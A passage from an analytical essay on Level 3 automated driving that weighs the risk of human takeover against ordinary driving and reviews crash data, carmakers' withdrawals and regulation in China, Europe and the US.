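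### Compared with ordinary driving

The conclusion that some risk remains is almost certainly true, but it would count against Level 3 only if that risk were greater than the risk of the human driving that Level 3 replaces. People who drive themselves also get tired, look at their phones and brake too late.

The risk from handovers can be written as

crashes per hour = *r* [(1 − *q*)*c* + *qh*]

where *r* is the number of requests per hour, *q* the share that drivers fail to answer, *c* the share of answered requests that end in a crash, and *h* the share of automatic stops that do. Suppose there are two requests an hour and one answered request in 100,000 ends in a crash. Suppose also that another vehicle hits one stopped car in 1,000 in a slow queue, but one in 50 on a fast, open road.

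| Requests unanswered | Slow queue | Fast, open road |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | One crash in 25,000 hours | One in 2,400 hours |
| 0.1% | One in 45,000 hours | One in 17,000 hours |
| None | One in 50,000 hours | One in 50,000 hours |

These inputs are invented, but comparing the results shows which ones matter. Making drivers ten times as reliable reduces crashes by less than half in the queue but by 86 per cent on the fast road, so the quality of the request and the driver's state matter far more there. Some risk remains even if a driver answers every request, because she may drive badly afterwards. If manual driving in the same traffic led to one crash in 10,000 hours, the system with 1 per cent of requests unanswered would easily meet that standard in the queue but fail to meet it on the fast road.

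The comparison must also include crashes that the system causes while it is driving, which the formula leaves out. The reply from ordinary driving depends on the assumption that these are rare. Regulators at least aim for this. China's new standard requires a system to be no less safe than a competent and attentive human driver, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. That is stricter than requiring it to match the average driver, who is not always attentive.

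The comparison also has to be with human drivers in similar conditions and similar cars. A Level 3 system that operates only in traffic jams should have few serious crashes, because human drivers also have few in jams. The buyer of a new luxury saloon would otherwise be driving it with automatic emergency braking, so a comparison with the average car on the road would overstate the system's safety benefit.

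### Crash and takeover data from cars in use

Almost no data exist for that comparison. Hua and colleagues found no crash involving a Level 3 system in the American regulator's reports up to 13 June 2025, but BMW had not sold its system in the United States, so the finding covers only Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. According to Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, Drive Pilot worked on certain stretches of highway in two US states, and owners had to pay $2,500 a year to activate it.

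A crash-free record is stronger evidence of safety when it covers a longer distance. If cars travel *d* kilometres without a crash, the highest crash rate consistent with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*d*. If 1,000 owners each covered 1,000 km in automated mode without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as one crash in 333,000 km. Showing that it was below one in a million kilometres would take three million crash-free kilometres. Serious injuries are rarer than crashes, so showing that their rate was low would take even more. Without a published distance, readers cannot tell whether a record of zero crashes reflects a very safe system or one that hardly anybody used.

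Crash reports would also leave out most failed takeovers. If a driver sleeps through a request and the car stops itself without crashing, the driver has failed as a fallback but there is no crash to report. Cars approved under Regulation 157 have to record requests and automatic stops, so manufacturers could count how many drivers responded, but they do not seem to have released any such count. Hua and colleagues expect the UN's broader framework to require manufacturers to report on safety after their systems go on sale, which may lead them to release one.

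Large test programmes do not supply the missing evidence. Guo Shougang, an official at China's industry ministry, told a conference in October 2026 that the country's total test distance exceeded 220 million km, according to Economic Information Daily's *L3准入试点扩容 多要素推动自动驾驶商业化落地* (2026). That figure is not evidence of safety without a count of crashes or missed takeover requests, and most test drivers are presumably paid to stay alert. Li Bin, the founder of the carmaker Nio, said at the same conference that insurers and other third parties would have to supply real accident rates.

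Reuters' *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* gives good reason to want independent figures. It refers to the news agency's earlier finding that Tesla had exaggerated the safety statistics of its supervised system, which the company presented as ten times safer than human drivers.

### Supervised Level 2 instead

Carmakers that give up Level 3 mostly switch to a more capable Level 2 system, which still relies on a person. The driver should not have to work out what the traffic is doing from scratch, but she may not get a takeover request.

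The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, wrote in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) that the better the automation works, the harder drivers find it to stay vigilant. They blink for longer and more often, their minds wander, and they are more tempted to text. Resolving to pay attention does not solve the problem, even for drivers who understand the system's limits. The institute cited a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway divider while its driver was playing a game on his phone.

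Its remedies resemble the rules for Level 3. It recommended several ways of monitoring the driver, reminders that escalate from a visual signal to pulses of the brakes, and a gradual stop with hazard lights if the driver still does not respond. The car should then lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the drive. The premise that an automatic stop is not safe everywhere therefore also applies to Level 2.

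Level 2 systems have improved a great deal since 2020, which by the institute's reasoning makes the attention problem worse. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that Mercedes-Benz's new American system allows hands-free driving at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) on some highways. He tried the company's related city system for 45 minutes in San Francisco and felt less mentally tired than after driving the same streets himself, though he had to step in at roadworks. As a journalist testing a new product with an engineer beside him, he was unlikely to stop paying attention, but an owner on her two-hundredth commute might.

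Moving from Level 3 to Level 2 therefore means that a driver who could look away in a slow queue and get ten seconds' notice must instead keep watching at motorway speed and may get no notice. It is not known whether Level 2 causes fewer crashes. Anyone who rejects Level 3 because people are poor fallbacks should at least have the same doubt about Level 2.

### Level 4 on limited roads

Level 4 removes the first two premises, because the car does not need anyone in it to respond, but the third remains. A driverless car also has to stop somewhere when it cannot continue, and a passenger may be unable to move it. People also remain involved remotely, and China's new standard covers remote assistance, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

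Operators keep the task manageable by limiting where the cars go. In one Beijing zone, more than 1,500 vehicles have covered over 70 million km, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem*. The article calls this safe testing but gives no crash rate, and the fleet includes road sweepers and delivery vehicles as well as taxis. Limiting the area does not guarantee safety. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its permit in October 2023 after crashes with an emergency vehicle and a pedestrian, according to Hua and colleagues.

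Unlike a taxi, which can stay inside its zone, a private car has to take its owner home, even if she lives outside it. A Level 4 car that reached the edge of its domain would still need the owner to take over, but it could park and wait until she was ready. That removes the time limit on taking over, which is the main difficulty with Level 3. But Level 4 is some way off for private buyers. Jörg Burzer, Mercedes-Benz's chief technology officer, does not expect it in the company's production cars until after 2030.

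### Why carmakers withdrew

Mercedes-Benz dropped Drive Pilot from its updated S-Class in January 2026 and later from the EQS. BMW confirmed in February that the updated 7 Series would not have Personal Pilot. Stellantis had shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025.

The companies gave commercial reasons. Mercedes-Benz cited lukewarm demand and high production costs, according to Auto.cz, and Burzer later said it had been too early. The company had also ended its contract with the supplier of its lidar, a laser-based sensor, as Jacobs reports. BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand for the €6,000 option, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Stellantis's reasons were high costs, technological challenges and doubts about demand, according to Reuters. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that developing a motorway Level 3 system costs up to $1.5 billion, about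 twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities.

None of these explanations mentions a crash or a failed takeover, but a company has little reason to volunteer such a finding, so the withdrawals are not evidence either way about whether drivers were reliable. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the handover problem, but this is an analyst's opinion, presented without takeover data.

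The replies to the argument against relying on a human fallback are plausible because Level 3 systems are limited to low speeds, good weather and approved roads. Those limits are also why customers found so little use for the systems. A carmaker that wants to sell Level 3 has to relax them, which makes the systems harder to defend.

### What comes next

The planned systems do relax them. Ford intends to offer eyes-off driving on affordable electric cars from 2028, and General Motors aims to launch its own system on the Cadillac Escalade IQ the same year. Honda has also announced plans for a new system. *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026) quotes an analyst who expects a whole group of companies to offer systems that work at highway speeds around 2028.

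Reports conflict on whether Mercedes-Benz will continue with Level 3. Perez reports in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that the company will skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4. Auto.cz and WardsAuto describe work on a new Level 3 system for speeds of up to 130 km/h, and in June 2026 Mercedes-Benz's head of driver assistance said the company was not giving up on Level 3. A new Level 3 system looks more likely, although no launch date is public.

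The defence based on slow traffic no longer applies at 130 km/h, so more depends on how early the car can call the driver and how well it can leave the lane on its own. General Motors has put hundreds of volunteers in a simulator, where many play Candy Crush until the car calls them back, and it measures how long they take to regain full control. A manager there wants drivers to leave the car alone when it is handling the situation, so the company is also testing whether they defer to it. St. John and Householder report no results from these tests.

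In the United States, manufacturers must seek approval state by state because no federal regulation covers such systems. In Europe, each country must change its national law even after a system has UN approval for 130 km/h, and few have done so apart from Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, according to S&P Global. Supervised systems are spreading faster. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Level 2 system for whole journeys in November 2026, as CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* reports, and an EU vote on Tesla's system was due on 15 December.

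China is moving towards Level 3 while German carmakers retreat. In December 2025 it approved two models, one from BAIC for up to 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing and one from Changan for up to 50 km/h in congestion in Chongqing. Drivers may look away but may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the belt. Private buyers could only book rides in these cars, not yet drive them, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. The fallback driver was presumably a trained employee, so even a full record of the pilot would be weak evidence about ordinary owners.

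Guo said in October 2026 that a second round of approvals was under way. *Первый китайский автопроизводитель начал испытания автопилота уровня L3* (2026), however, says that Xpeng, Li Auto, BYD and Avatr have already received permits like the first two, though this may be a confusion between approval of a model and permission to test. The same article reports that BAIC and Huawei have begun testing a Level 3 minivan on motorways at up to 120 km/h.

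From 1 July 2027, China's mandatory standard will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, according to Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles*. Volkswagen has a permit to test in Hefei and hopes to start delivering Level 3 cars in China in the second half of 2027, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives China permit to test Level 3 system*.
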